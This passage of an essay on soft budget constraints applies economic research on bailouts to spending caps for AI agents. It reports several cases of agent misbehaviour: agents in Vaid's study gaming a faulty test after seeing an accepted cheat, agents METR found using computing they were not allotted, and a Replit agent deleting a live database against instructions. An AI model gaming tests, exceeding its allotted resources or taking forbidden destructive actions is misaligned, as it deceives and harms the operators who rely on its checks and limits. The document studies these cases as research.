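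A bank can keep a bad loan on its books at close to full value as long as the borrower keeps paying interest, whereas a company has already paid for its agent's tokens, so continuing the run doesn't hide that cost. Continuing can still hide the failure, because the manager who promised to modernise the old programs by March can keep describing the work as "in progress" while the agent is running.

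The company can find out which problem it has by showing the manager who approves spending increases how similar runs have turned out. Suppose an agent asks for a third $100, and the records show that only one in five runs that reached this point went on to finish. A manager who had only trusted a bad forecast would stop the run, so one who approves the increase anyway probably has the same problem as the banks, and a better forecast won't solve it.

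## Whether the expectation of more money changes behaviour

In Kornai's account, firms spent more freely because they expected a rescue. AI agents and the people who launch them could also spend more freely if they expect a cap to be raised. An agent that has seen its caps raised might choose a slower, more thorough method and reach the next cap with the job unfinished.

The effect of expecting more money is hard to test because nobody can observe an expectation directly. A town may borrow heavily because it expects a bailout or because its main employer has closed. The closure could also lead to a bailout, so heavy borrowing and bailouts would go together even if the town had never expected help. Economists have therefore looked for events that changed what recipients expected without changing how much money they needed.

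### Swedish towns and their neighbours

Between 1979 and 1992, Sweden's central government made 1,408 discretionary transfers to local governments. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, used these transfers to estimate how much more a local government borrows when it expects help. Going from a hard to a soft constraint raised a local government's debt by more than 20% on average, or about 3.5% of total personal income.

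An earlier working paper, Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg (2003), *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, covers 286 municipalities and 1,697 bailouts from 1974 onwards. It assumes that a council judges its chances of a bailout from past bailouts of its own and neighbouring municipalities. The researchers used these past bailouts to predict each municipality's chance of getting another, then compared its debt with that predicted chance rather than with the bailouts it later received. This was meant to separate borrowing that led to a bailout from borrowing encouraged by the prospect of one.

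When the researchers estimated expectations from a municipality's own bailout history, one that was certain of a bailout had 6% to 10% more debt than one that was certain of getting none. When they used neighbours' bailouts instead, the effect was roughly four times as large. Councils may pay close attention to their neighbours' bailouts, but neighbouring towns also share an economy. If a local industry collapses, several towns may need bailouts and also borrow more, so the estimated effect of expectations could include debt that the slump caused. This is the main doubt about the Swedish results, since the method works only if past bailouts affect today's debt through expectations alone.

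A later Swedish programme also suggests that a rescue doesn't have to encourage overspending. In *Assist or Desist?*, Dietrichson and Ellegård (2012) compared the costs and budget surplus of each of 36 municipalities that received conditional bailouts with those of similar municipalities over the following decade. The rescued municipalities were no less disciplined afterwards, and may have become more so. A company that raises a cap only after the employee has agreed to a smaller task or a cheaper model may likewise avoid encouraging her to overspend.

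### German banks that lost their guarantee

Local governments own Germany's savings banks, and until 2001 the state guaranteed the banks' debts. Private banks complained that this was an unfair advantage, and in July 2001 the European Union made Germany end the guarantee. The savings banks had done nothing that year to cause the change, so economists could treat it as a natural experiment in hardening a budget constraint.

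In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014) studied 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. A 2012 draft by Gropp and colleagues describes how they used the accounts of 87,702 of the banks' business customers, mostly small and medium-sized firms, to calculate each firm's Z-score. This score combines measures such as profits, sales and debt into one number, and a higher score means a lower risk of failure.

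After the guarantee ended, the average customer's Z-score rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. The banks also charged their remaining customers an extra 0.88 percentage points of interest, even though these customers were safer than before. Banks that had lent to the riskiest firms changed the most. Germany went into recession in 2002, which should have made the typical applicant weaker. The researchers found no similar move towards safety at 877 German banks that had never had the guarantee.

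Until July 2005, the savings banks could still issue guaranteed debt as long as it fell due by the end of 2015. Much of the change therefore came while new borrowing could still be guaranteed, which makes it useful evidence about expectations. However, investors' expectations had changed too. They demanded higher yields on savings banks' bonds as soon as they heard the news, and this pressure, which an employee with a token allowance does not face, may explain part of the banks' caution.

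The main doubt comes from another group of banks that lost the same guarantee, the Landesbanken, which are large regional banks owned by the German states and the savings banks. Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found that these banks lent to riskier borrowers after 2001, and at lower interest rates than other banks charged. The effect was strongest at the Landesbanken that expected their credit ratings to fall the most.

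Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the profits that the Landesbanken stood to lose. A bank that expects healthy profits has good reason to avoid bankruptcy, and without the guarantee the Landesbanken could expect less. Meanwhile, the four-year transition let them keep borrowing cheaply, and they issued far more guaranteed bonds while they could. The paper also cites a point by Germany's council of economic advisers that the reform should not have affected savings banks directly, because they relied mainly on insured deposits. It is therefore not obvious why the savings banks reacted so strongly.

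Ending bailouts can make recipients more careful or more reckless, depending on what they have left to lose and how much notice they get. If a company announces in June that it will stop raising caps in September, it may receive many large requests in July and August.

### Overstaffed firms in China

Li and Liang (1998), in *Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint*, examined whether loss-making enterprises cut their costs during China's market reforms. They found that wages for workers outside production, investments with below-average returns, and excessive bonuses all contributed significantly to the losses. They found no evidence that firms cut any of the three in response to losing money.

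Li and Liang took each kind of spending as support for a different explanation of softness: politicians wanted firms to provide jobs, creditors could not tell good investments from bad or commit to refusing the bad ones, and managers shared out money among themselves. Unlike the Swedish and German studies, theirs didn't use a change in firms' expectations. It shows that the firms failed to adjust, which the theory predicts but which could have other causes.

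One possibility is that the state's demands caused both the overstaffing and the rescue. Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, calls this the policy burden hypothesis. The state requires a firm to keep workers it doesn't need and then covers the resulting losses. The firm would then be overstaffed because of this requirement rather than because it expects money, and selling it to private owners would not help as long as the requirement remained.

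The same ambiguity affects AI budgets. A team at Uber that overspent might have been counting on a bigger budget or trying to climb the company's leaderboard. The company could distinguish these motives by removing the leaderboard and leaving its policy on budget increases unchanged.

### How an agent could learn that caps are negotiable

An agent may have no memory of earlier runs and nothing to lose, so a test of what it has learned should look only at how it spends. Suppose two copies of an agent receive the same task and the same $5 cap. The first has a record of three earlier caps that the operator raised on request, and the second has a record of three runs that ended at the cap. Suppose the first then reads more files, starts a thorough rewrite and reaches $5 with nothing finished, while the second delivers a modest repair for $4.50. The record has then changed how they spend, and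 in that limited sense the first copy has learned that caps are negotiable.

The operator might prefer the rewrite, which could resemble Dewatripont and Maskin's slow but valuable projects. The test shows only whether past raises affect spending, not whether the effect is bad.

An agent's spending could come to reflect past raises in four ways.

- **The current session.** An operator raises the cap from $5 to $15 and the agent resumes. If the software adds a message about the raise to the text that the model reads, the agent can take it into account when it approaches $15. If the software changes the limit without telling the model, the agent has nothing to learn from.
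- **Stored memory.** Some agents keep notes between sessions. A note such as "budget extended twice last week, both times approved" would reach an agent that had no other record of those runs.
- **Training.** A developer may reward a model for finishing tasks and let unfinished training runs continue past their limits. Longer runs would then earn more reward, and the model could acquire a habit of carrying on that appears in new sessions without any notes.
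- **The person who launches the agent.** She notices that the company usually grants her requests, so she sets larger tasks. The agent itself need not learn anything.

Clearing the session or deleting the notes would remove the first two influences but would not change the model's training or the employee's memory. A company would therefore need to know which of the four influences was affecting behaviour before trying to fix it.

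### Does telling an agent about its cap help?

If agents ignore a cap, they will probably ignore its history too. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling an agent about its cap makes a difference. In 5,835 runs, agents tried to repair short faulty programs. An agent could make up to ten attempts, and after each one it learned only how many hidden tests its program had passed. Most runs used the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B.

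The main experiment had 136 tasks and a cap of 1,532 tokens, which was meant to allow about two attempts. The researchers ran every task four times under each of five conditions, for 544 runs per condition. They did not enforce the cap in two of the conditions. In the three where they enforced it, they told the agent nothing, told it the size of its budget, or added an irrelevant sentence of similar length describing the task as part of a batch of automated evaluations. The irrelevant sentence served as a placebo, because adding any sentence to a prompt can change how a model behaves.

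| Condition | Cap enforced? | Sentence added | Tasks solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | None | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Information only | No | Budget | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Silent cap | Yes | None | 53.5% | 630 |
| Placebo | Yes | Irrelevant | 60.7% | 602 |
| Announced cap | Yes | Budget | 57.9% | 609 |

Silently enforcing the cap reduced the share of tasks solved by 20 percentage points and cut tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. Most of that reduction came from failed runs. Even the baseline had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and 136 of its 544 runs reached it. If each used nearly 40,000 tokens, those runs account for almost all of the baseline's token use.

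Announcing the cap did not help. Agents that knew their budget had a success rate 2.8 points lower than agents that had read the irrelevant sentence, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.2 points lower to 0.7 points higher. Before the experiment, the researchers had chosen ten points as the smallest effect that would matter, so they could rule out a benefit of that size. They would have reached a different conclusion without the irrelevant sentence as a placebo, because success rates were 4.4 points higher with the announced cap than with the silent one. The irrelevant sentence raised them by 7.2 points over the silent cap, and nobody knows why. The researchers tested only one such sentence, and its mention of evaluations may have affected the result.

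Other ways of telling the agent about its budget did no better. The agent solved 58.0% of tasks when it saw a running count of its remaining tokens, compared with 58.7% when it saw an irrelevant message at each step. It solved 56.5% when asked to plan its work within the budget, and 54.3% when warned that the attempt would end if it went over.

The researchers also varied the cap on a smaller set of 18 programs. Agents solved 63.0% of the tasks when the cap was meant to cover one attempt, 70.8% when it was meant to cover two and 82.4% when it was meant to cover four. These figures combine silent and announced caps. An early result on this set suggested that announcing the tightest cap might raise the share solved by 7.4 points, so the researchers repeated the comparison on the 136 tasks with a cap of 1,000 tokens. In the repeat, announcing the cap lowered the share solved by 4.2 points compared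 with the placebo, with a confidence interval from 8.1 to 0.2 points lower.

On the larger set, the tight cap did no more harm than the medium one. Agents under a silent cap solved 57.4% of the tasks with the tight cap of 1,000 tokens and 53.5% with the medium cap of 1,532. This may be because of how the software enforced the caps. Before each call it reserved 512 tokens for the answer, and it blocked any call that might exceed the cap. After a typical first attempt of 500 or 600 tokens, even the medium cap often left too little for a second attempt. Every run that failed under the medium cap failed because it lacked the budget to continue, although the average run had spent only about 40% of its budget. An agent that gets only one attempt has almost nothing to plan, so it gains little from knowing its budget.

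The experiment's other limits also leave open whether a stronger agent with an hour of work ahead of it would use the information about its budget. The models were small by late-2026 standards, and each task was a single short function. The second model was weaker still, solving 11.1% of its tasks without a cap and none with one. The researchers had planned to test leading commercial models on large software projects, where an agent must decide how much to read before it starts editing, but they could not afford the cloud computing.

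The experiment also tested only the effect of telling agents about their budget, not the effect of past increases. Every run started afresh, and no agent saw a cap raised. The condition closest to a soft constraint was the information-only one, in which agents read that they had 1,532 tokens but could keep going. On average they used six times that amount, and 121 of the 544 runs reached the hidden limit of 40,000 tokens. The agents may not have deliberately ignored the figure, because they had no running count and the software kept prompting them to try again.

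The design would be easy to extend. All the agents would work under the same enforced cap, but half would first read that the operator had raised the last two caps, and the other half would read an irrelevant message of the same length. Nabi and colleagues also note that a benchmark can't show what happens when people override caps and resubmit stopped runs over several months. That would require field experiments inside companies.

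### What agents learn from precedent

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), a study of cheating, offers indirect evidence that agents respond to what their operators have previously let pass. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them built on GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and required agents to report any task they could not complete as specified.

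When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, in which the software had marked each submission as accepted or rejected. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. With GPT-4.1, the cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% after one accepted cheat and to 94% after three.

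An accepted cheat shows an agent a working method and signals that the method is allowed, whereas a past raise in the cap signals only permission. Vaid separated the two effects by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents read in the file that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. The method alone was therefore enough for most agents. The acceptance had a smaller effect, but it is the better guide to what a history of raised caps might do.

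Agents also responded to a stated rule when they had seen no precedent for it. When agents were told in their instructions that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. An operator who tells an agent that she normally approves requests for more money might influence it in the same way before she has approved any.

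Two further experiments tested whether a precedent carries over within a session and through stored memory. Agents first solved a problem with an accepted cheat in view, then a new problem with an empty file. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the precedent's effect disappeared when the agent could no longer read it and had to rely on notes.

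If raised caps work similarly, the current session is the more likely of these two routes. But in Vaid's experiment the first agent chose what to write in the notes, and a note that plainly recorded two approved raises might have more influence. Cheating also did not always carry over from one problem to the next. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second.

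Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. A result for one model may not hold for another, so experiments on raised caps would need to cover several models.

Cheating also differs from spending, so the effect of raises could be stronger or weaker. An agent that plans around a likely raise usually breaks no rule, whereas Vaid's agents had to break an explicit one, which could make the effect of raises stronger. But planning around a raise is harder than copying a cheat, because it requires some idea of what the job will cost, and agents forecast costs badly.

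### Do models respond to payoffs?

A soft constraint changes a recipient's behaviour only if the recipient responds to incentives. Some models do when the incentives appear in the prompt. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested this with a game in which an agent loses points by helping its partner. The agent can earn 0.35 points by answering an easy question, or it can give up those points and pay a fee to find out which of its partner's options is dangerous. The partner then avoids that option, and the agent receives a share of the team's reward.

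Malenfant scripted the partner's moves so that helping always worked. With the values he chose, an agent that cares only about its own points should help if

its share of the team's reward > 0.35 + fee

With a fee of 0.10, for example, it should help only if its share is above 45%. Malenfant recorded 3,015 decisions for each model while varying the fee and the share. GPT-5.6 Sol never helped when its share was just below the threshold and always helped when its share was just above it. On average, it switched at a share within 0.013 of the prediction. Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 also switched close to the threshold.

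Claude Fable 5 answered every question about the payoffs correctly, yet it helped in 98% of the decisions where helping would lose it points. In another version, which had no scripted partner, it helped in 56% of episodes when there was no fee for helping but in only 6% when the fee was 0.15, although the team as a whole would still have gained. A model's response in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its response in another.

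These results show that some models can adjust costly effort to terms they have just read. An agent might adjust similarly if its operator wrote that a second $5 was available for a thorough repair but not for a quick one. However, the game stated every payoff exactly and had no budget that anyone could raise. An agent that infers its chances of another raise from two earlier ones has much less information.

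Contract theory makes a more precise prediction about how spending depends on who pays. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) consider a contractor who uses a language model to do a client's work. The contractor pays for the tokens and receives a share of the value of the result. Accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off at a maximum M. If r measures how fast it rises and c is the cost of a token, the contractor earns most by spending

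tokens = (1/r) × ln(share × M × r / c)

Suppose M is 80%, r is 0.002, and a token's cost, c, is 0.02 of what one percentage point of accuracy is worth. With a 25% share, the contractor should spend about 350 tokens. If the client also agreed to pay half the cost of the tokens, c would fall to 0.01 and the contractor should spend about 690. Like Kornai's firms, it spends more because someone else is paying part of the cost. With a share of 12.5% or less and no contribution from the client towards tokens, it should spend nothing.

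Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to measurements from six pairs of open language models. They then had simple trial-and-error algorithms play the client and the contractor, and the algorithms settled close to the predicted choices. Because no language model read a contract or decided how hard to work, the result is better evidence about learning from rewards than about how agents interpret their instructions.

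Training reinforces whatever earns a reward. If a developer does not penalise a model for tokens used past a limit, training could favour longer runs, just as a subsidy favours using more tokens. Vaid cites several studies in which models that learned to cheat on some training tasks also cheated on unrelated ones, so habits learned in training can carry over to other tasks. It is still conjecture that training on runs with extended limits makes a model treat caps as negotiable. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with firm limits and one with limits that the developer often extends, and then giving both the same $5 cap.

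### What the person launching the agent learns

The evidence is strongest for the fourth route, in which the person who launches the agent learns that more money is available. The Swedish and German studies both suggest that recipients change their behaviour when their chances of a rescue change, although both results can be disputed. An employee can remember last month's increase in the spending cap, hear about a colleague's, and launch a poor run once another increase seems likely enough.

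The larger effect of neighbours' bailouts in Sweden suggests that a company should look beyond an employee's own requests. If one team gets an extra $2,000 and others hear about it, several of them may plan larger projects. Those teams would have no raise on record, even though another team's raise had changed what they did.

However, councils and banks manage large sums over many years. An employee may give little thought to whether a $100 cap will hold, particularly if she has no stake in the money. She may also launch bigger tasks because she has become better at using agents. Her spending and the number of cap increases she is granted would then grow together without one causing the other.

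A company could distinguish between these explanations with a small version of the German reform. Suppose an administrator who approves nearly every request leaves, and a stricter colleague takes over half of the departments. If employees in those departments launch smaller runs as soon as they hear about the change, before the new administrator has refused anyone, the expectation of more money was affecting what they launched. If they change nothing until their own requests are refused, they probably weren't counting on more money.

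## Spending that moves outside the cap

An employee whose administrator refuses every request to raise her cap may still find other money. She can switch to a second AI tool with its own cap, or have her agent rent a cloud machine that another department pays for. The company would record her as within her cap, even though her work cost as much as before. Governments in Eastern Europe had this problem on a much larger scale after 1989, when they cut the subsidies that had kept loss-making firms open.

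### From subsidies to unpaid bills

*A költségvetési korlát megkeményítése a posztszocialista országokban* (Kornai, 2000) describes five kinds of support for failing firms in the former socialist countries. The state paid them subsidies or was lenient about their taxes. Banks lent them money that they were unlikely to repay. Suppliers waited for overdue payments, and workers waited months for their wages. Subsidies were the most visible of the five, and Kornai thinks this is why they fell noticeably once governments promised a market economy.

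An unpaid tax bill supports a firm much as a subsidy does. A firm that owes 10 million in tax but doesn't pay can spend the money on wages, just as if it had paid the tax and received 10 million back. If the state later collects the full sum with interest, the support was only a loan.

The kinds of support moved differently in Kornai's figures, which come from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The figures give subsidies and unpaid taxes as percentages of GDP, and bad loans as a percentage of all bank loans.

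| Country | Subsidies | Unpaid taxes | Bad loans, 1994 to 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 15.5% (1989) to 0.8% (1996) | 4.7% (1990) to 13.4% (1996) | 7% to 13% |
| Romania | 7.0% (1990) to 4.3% (1996) | 1.5% (1992) to 5.1% (1996) | 19% to 57% |
| Poland | 10.2% (1989) to 1.7% (1996) | 1.1% (1990) to 3.6% (1995) | 29% to 10% |
| Hungary | 7.0% (1990) to 3.8% (1996) | Not given | 18% to 4% |

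Bulgaria cut its subsidies to firms by about 95%, but firms' unpaid taxes almost tripled. The two columns can't be added, because subsidies are annual payments while the unpaid taxes include debts from earlier years. *Fiscal Policy Under a Currency Board Arrangement* (Dobrinsky, 2000) gives the new debts for each year. In 1996 Bulgarian firms added 7.9% of GDP to what they owed the state and 2.9% of GDP to the interest they owed on loans. With subsidies of 0.8%, the total was 11.6% of GDP. Support had probably fallen since 1989, but by much less than the cut in subsidies suggests.

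Some of the unpaid tax had little to do with rescuing failing firms. Firms that reported a profit accounted for 4.8 of the 7.9 points. Consumer prices roughly quadrupled during 1996, so any firm could gain by paying its taxes late unless the penalties kept up with inflation. But Claessens and Peters (1997), in *State enterprise performance and soft budget constraints*, found that the large loss-makers did depend on unpaid taxes and bank loans to cover their losses, and that the lending used up the banks' capital. Many banks closed in the crisis that followed.

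In Russia, hidden support grew by about as much as open support shrank. According to *Russia* (Morozov and Sundberg, 2000), subsidies to firms fell from 8.6% of GDP in 1997 to 5.9% in 1998, while support through unpaid taxes and "offsets" rose from 7.4% to 10.4%. Total support went from 16.0% to 16.3%.

In an offset, a firm settles its tax bill with goods instead of cash. If the state accepts goods worth 70 million roubles as payment for 100 million in tax, the firm receives a 30 million rouble subsidy that appears in no budget. Mumssen, an economist at the International Monetary Fund, reports in *Barter and Arrears in Russia* (2000) that these deals tended to overvalue the goods, sometimes because managers and officials had a private arrangement. Mumssen also warned that banning tax payments in goods would achieve less if firms then stopped paying the tax at all.

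The Russian figures don't prove that cutting subsidies caused the rise in hidden support. The government defaulted on some of its debts in 1998, and many firms may have stopped paying taxes because they had no cash. But firms' overdue bills had been growing for years, from 20% of GDP in 1992 to almost 50% in 1998, and Mumssen attributes part of that growth to the subsidy cuts of the early 1990s. Pinto, Drebentsov and Morozov, in *Give growth and macroeconomic stability in Russia a chance*, link the 1998 collapse to the conflict between the state's attempt to bring inflation down quickly and its bailouts of firms through unpaid bills.

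Economists disagreed on the size of even the open subsidies. Kornai's table puts them at 1.3% of Russian GDP in 1995, and Morozov and Sundberg put them at 8.6%, presumably because the two sources counted different payments. In their 2003 survey, Kornai, Maskin and Roland warn against measuring softness by a single channel of support, since others may grow as that one shrinks.

When a government cuts subsidies, other forms of support don't always grow by the same amount. Poland cut its subsidies by 8.5% of GDP. Unpaid taxes rose at first but peaked at 5.3% of GDP and then declined, and bad loans fell by two-thirds. In *Government Subsidies to Enterprises in Central and Eastern Europe*, Schaffer estimated that new tax debts came to about 2% of GDP a year in Poland, Hungary and their neighbours, and found that a small number of unprofitable firms owed most of the debt. Even so, Schaffer concluded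 in *Do Firms in Transition Economies Have Soft Budget Constraints* (1997) that unpaid taxes were the main source of soft budgets in the countries that reformed fastest.

Kornai argues that a struggling firm turns to whichever source of money is easiest to tap, so a government has to close all of them together. He credits Hungary with doing this better than most countries. Hungarian firms became more punctual with their taxes and with their suppliers at the same time, though Kornai still didn't consider their budgets hard.

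### Californian hospitals and their counties

Total funding can also stay the same when a funder adds money. In 1990 California created a programme to improve hospital care for poor people. A hospital qualified if at least 25% of its costs came from patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. The next year it received an extra $240 to $1,052 for each day a Medicaid patient spent there. Hospitals that qualified at the start had been taking in $3.87 billion a year, and the programme paid them more than $1.70 billion in its first year.

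In *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, Duggan (2000) followed 397 hospitals, including 85 owned by local governments, from 1987 to 1995. For the 371 that published accounts, he compared each hospital's finances before the programme with its average for 1992 to 1995. He then estimated how the changes depended on the hospital's payments from the programme and on who owned it.

For every $100 that a public hospital received from the programme, local government cut its own funding by about $104. The estimate isn't precise enough to distinguish this from $100, so the new money seems to have replaced the old dollar for dollar. Public hospitals' total revenue did not rise significantly. Private hospitals had received almost nothing from local government, and they kept what the programme paid them. For every $100, net worth rose by $85 at non-profit hospitals and by $100 at for-profit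 ones. Most of this increase went into financial assets, and neither group spent significantly more on buildings or equipment.

Duggan treats this as a soft budget constraint, although it involved no bailout. A county that covers its hospital's shortfall pays less when the shortfall shrinks, so the hospital's managers gain little by bringing in more money. Private hospitals sought the Medicaid patients whom the programme had made profitable, while public hospitals hardly responded. The public hospitals' share of the state's Medicaid patients fell from over 42% to 29% in five years.

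The counties had more reason to cut their hospital funding than it appears from the figures, because the state required 23 of them to pay into the programme. The federal government matched what they paid. Suppose a county pays in $50, the federal government adds $50, and the county's hospital receives the $100. If the county then cuts its own funding for the hospital by $100, $50 of that cut only recovers what it paid in.

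The same thing can happen when a company gives a department money for AI agents. Suppose a department already spends $5,000 a month of its own budget on agents, and head office grants it another $5,000 for them. The department can use the grant to pay for its existing agents and spend its own $5,000 on travel. Spending on agents stays at $5,000, although head office's records show a new $5,000 programme. If head office later withdraws the grant, the department may cut travel and keep the agents.

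### Adding up the caps on one person

When one spending cap is nested inside another, the one with the least money left sets the limit. Separate caps, such as Uber's cap on each coding tool, allow total spending up to their sum.

An agent that can shop for itself has many more separate spending caps. In April, Cloudflare (2026), a web hosting company, announced a scheme it designed with the payments company Stripe. An agent can open an account, pick services from a catalogue and buy them without anyone entering card details. Stripe sends the provider a code that stands in for the user's card. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month with each provider. Cloudflare mentions no limit on the total across providers.

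Suppose a programmer uses three coding tools, each with a $200 monthly cap on its use of AI models. Each tool runs four agents, and each agent buys from five providers. If every agent has its own $100 limit with every provider, the most she can spend in a month is

3 × $200 + 3 × 4 × 5 × $100 = $6,600

That is 33 times the cap on a tool and 66 times the limit with a provider. She has 63 caps in all, and she could run up the full amount without exceeding any of them. The software could read every balance correctly, so this differs from the fault in which sub-agents overdraw one shared budget.

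Much depends on which agents share a limit, which Cloudflare doesn't specify.

| Who shares the $100 limit with a provider | Most she can spend on purchases | With model use added |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve agents | $500 | $1,100 |
| The four agents in one tool | $1,500 | $2,100 |
| Nobody, because each agent has its own | $6,000 | $6,600 |

The middle case could arise even if Stripe counts all of a user's agents together. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users, such as a coding tool, to take the same role as Stripe. Three tools that did so could each set a $100 limit with the same provider, without needing any information about the other two.

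These figures are maximums, and spending in most months would be far lower. An agent that repairs a fault in existing software may have no reason to buy anything. But twelve agents that follow the same faulty instruction could all overspend at once. Monthly limits also reset on the first of the month, so an agent can spend $100 with a provider on 31 March and another $100 on 1 April. In the worst case in the table, the agents could spend $12,000 in two days.

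A single $1,000 cap on everything the programmer's tools and agents spend would reduce all three totals to $1,000, and adding a fourth tool or a sixth provider wouldn't change that. Enforcing the cap requires checking every charge before it goes through, for example by requiring all the tools and providers to use one company card.

Raising a limit can also mean relying on alerts for spending that the old limit would have blocked. Cloudflare suggests that users who are ready to go above $100 set budget alerts on their accounts. A user who raises the limit from $100 to $2,000 and sets an alert at $500 gets a warning at $500, but nothing blocks spending until it reaches $2,000.

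### What a token meter misses

An agent's actions can cost its operator far more than the text it generates. Lin and colleagues distinguish an agent's external budget, which includes money, time and stock, from its internal budget, which is mostly tokens. Suppose an agent spends 60 cents on tokens one Friday evening and rents a cloud machine for the job at $4 an hour. The run finishes, but the agent leaves the machine on. By Monday morning, 62 hours later, the machine has cost $248. A $5 cap on the run would not have prevented this, because nearly all of the money was spent after the run ended.

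Subscriptions and domain names are similar, since they can renew long after the agent that bought them has stopped. The cost of services billed by use may also depend on how much other people use them. If an agent builds a website that becomes popular, the hosting bill grows with the number of visitors.

The common caps each count some of these costs.

| Cost | Cap on model use | $100 limit with a provider | Budget on the cloud account |
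|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's calls to the model | Yes | No | Only if the same account pays for the model |
| A domain bought through Stripe | No | Yes | No |
| A machine rented on the company's existing cloud account | No | No | Yes, but perhaps hours late |
| Time that staff spend checking the work | No | No | No |

Staff time can easily be the largest of the four. Suppose an agent makes 20 changes to a program each day, each using $3 of tokens. An engineer whose time costs $80 an hour takes 15 minutes to review each change, which costs $20. The day's work costs $60 in tokens and $400 in reviewing.

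The company then lowers the token cap, and the team switches to a cheaper model that costs $1 per change. The code is a little harder to follow, so each review takes 18 minutes and costs $24. The token bill falls by two-thirds, from $60 to $20, but the total cost rises from $460 to $500. A manager who looks only at the token bill will think the cap has saved money, much as a minister who looked only at subsidies might have thought Bulgaria had stopped supporting its firms.

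Spending can move outside a cap even when the agent isn't trying to evade it. If its instructions limit tokens but not purchases, an agent may reasonably buy a data set for $40 instead of spending $10 of tokens to assemble one. Once the tokens run low, the operator has left it only the more expensive option. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, also reported in August 2026 that agents under test had used computing they were not allotted.

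Forecasting how much an agent will commit to spending is at least as hard as forecasting how many tokens it will use. In the simulated warehouse that Lin and colleagues built from real company data, an agent managed stock over 24 weeks in 12 turns, so one short answer could decide two weeks of purchases. When the target was within reach, the models' predicted ranges for what they still needed contained the true amount 17% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

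The researchers compared these predictions with a simple rule that assumes the agent will keep spending at its average rate so far. The models usually predicted storage space more accurately than the rule did, especially early on, but the rule was often as accurate for money. An operator may therefore forecast an agent's spending as well with this rule as by asking the agent.

### Agents that earn money

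Caps are harder to define when an agent has income. The warehouse agent also sold its stock and could borrow, so its budgets affected one another. Holding more stock brought in more revenue but took up storage space, and borrowing gave the agent cash it later had to repay.

Suppose an agent runs a small online shop with $500 from its operator. It buys $500 of stock, sells it for $520, sets the $20 aside and buys another $500 of stock. After 20 rounds it has bought $10,000 of stock and earned $400, and the operator has never been more than $500 out of pocket. A $500 cap on net spending, meaning purchases minus sales, allows all of this, while a $500 cap on total purchases would have stopped the agent from restocking after the first round.

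The net cap suits a shop better, but it can miss debts. If a supplier gives the agent 30 days to pay, the agent can order $5,000 of stock without spending anything. Software that counts only payments will still show a balance of $500 until the bill arrives. If the goods don't sell, the operator owes $5,000 under a cap of $500. Russian firms relied on unpaid suppliers in much the same way. To keep such debts within the cap, the software has to count an order when the agent places it.

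An agent that lives entirely on its earnings, with nobody ready to top them up, has a hard budget constraint in Kornai's sense. It has to buy less when sales fall, but when sales go well its spending can grow without anyone's approval. Once an agent has saved $3,000, its operator can no longer influence it much by refusing to raise its $100 monthly allowance. Californian private hospitals built up reserves of this kind. The combined net worth of those that qualified for the programme roughly doubled, from about $500 million in 1990 to nearly $1.1 billion in 1995, and Duggan attributes almost all of the increase to the programme's payments.

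The operator could instead regain control of the agent's spending by collecting its earnings every week and giving it a fixed allowance. Counties in effect did this to their hospitals, whose managers then had little reason to seek out profitable patients. An agent might not lose interest in the same way, because it may pursue the goal in its instructions regardless of who keeps the money. But if demand doubles before Christmas, the agent will run out of stock unless the operator raises the allowance in time.

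## How much harm a spending cap can prevent

A spending cap limits harm only to the extent that doing more harm costs more money. If a company's cap counts every dollar that an agent spends or commits, always stops the agent in time, and is never raised, the company knows the most the agent can add to its bills. It still doesn't know how much damage the agent can do, because the amount an agent spends doesn't determine what it changes in the world. An agent can spend $300 on a report that nobody reads, or delete the customer records in a single step that costs 48 cents.

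### Harms that grow with the bill

Caps work best against runaway bills. A $100 cap checked before each call would have prevented 99.8% of the accounting agent's $50,000 bill. A cap also limits large-scale computation, provided it covers rented machines as well as tokens. At $4 an hour, an agent with $100 can rent at most 25 hours of machine time for any purpose.

A spending cap limits mass messaging only when the model writes each message. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 tokens about each recipient and writes a personal email of 300 tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, each email costs 2 cents, so a $10 cap stops the agent after 500 emails. But the agent could instead write one email and a short program that sends it to 100,000 addresses, which might take only a step or two.

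### Harms that take a single step

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit, a software company, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying the product. He had told it not to change anything without his permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin managed to restore the data, so the lasting harm was small. A spending cap would not have prevented the deletion, because a command to delete a database is only a few words long and costs little to generate.

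The most a company can lose on a run is

greatest loss = cap + greatest damage the agent can do before reaching the cap

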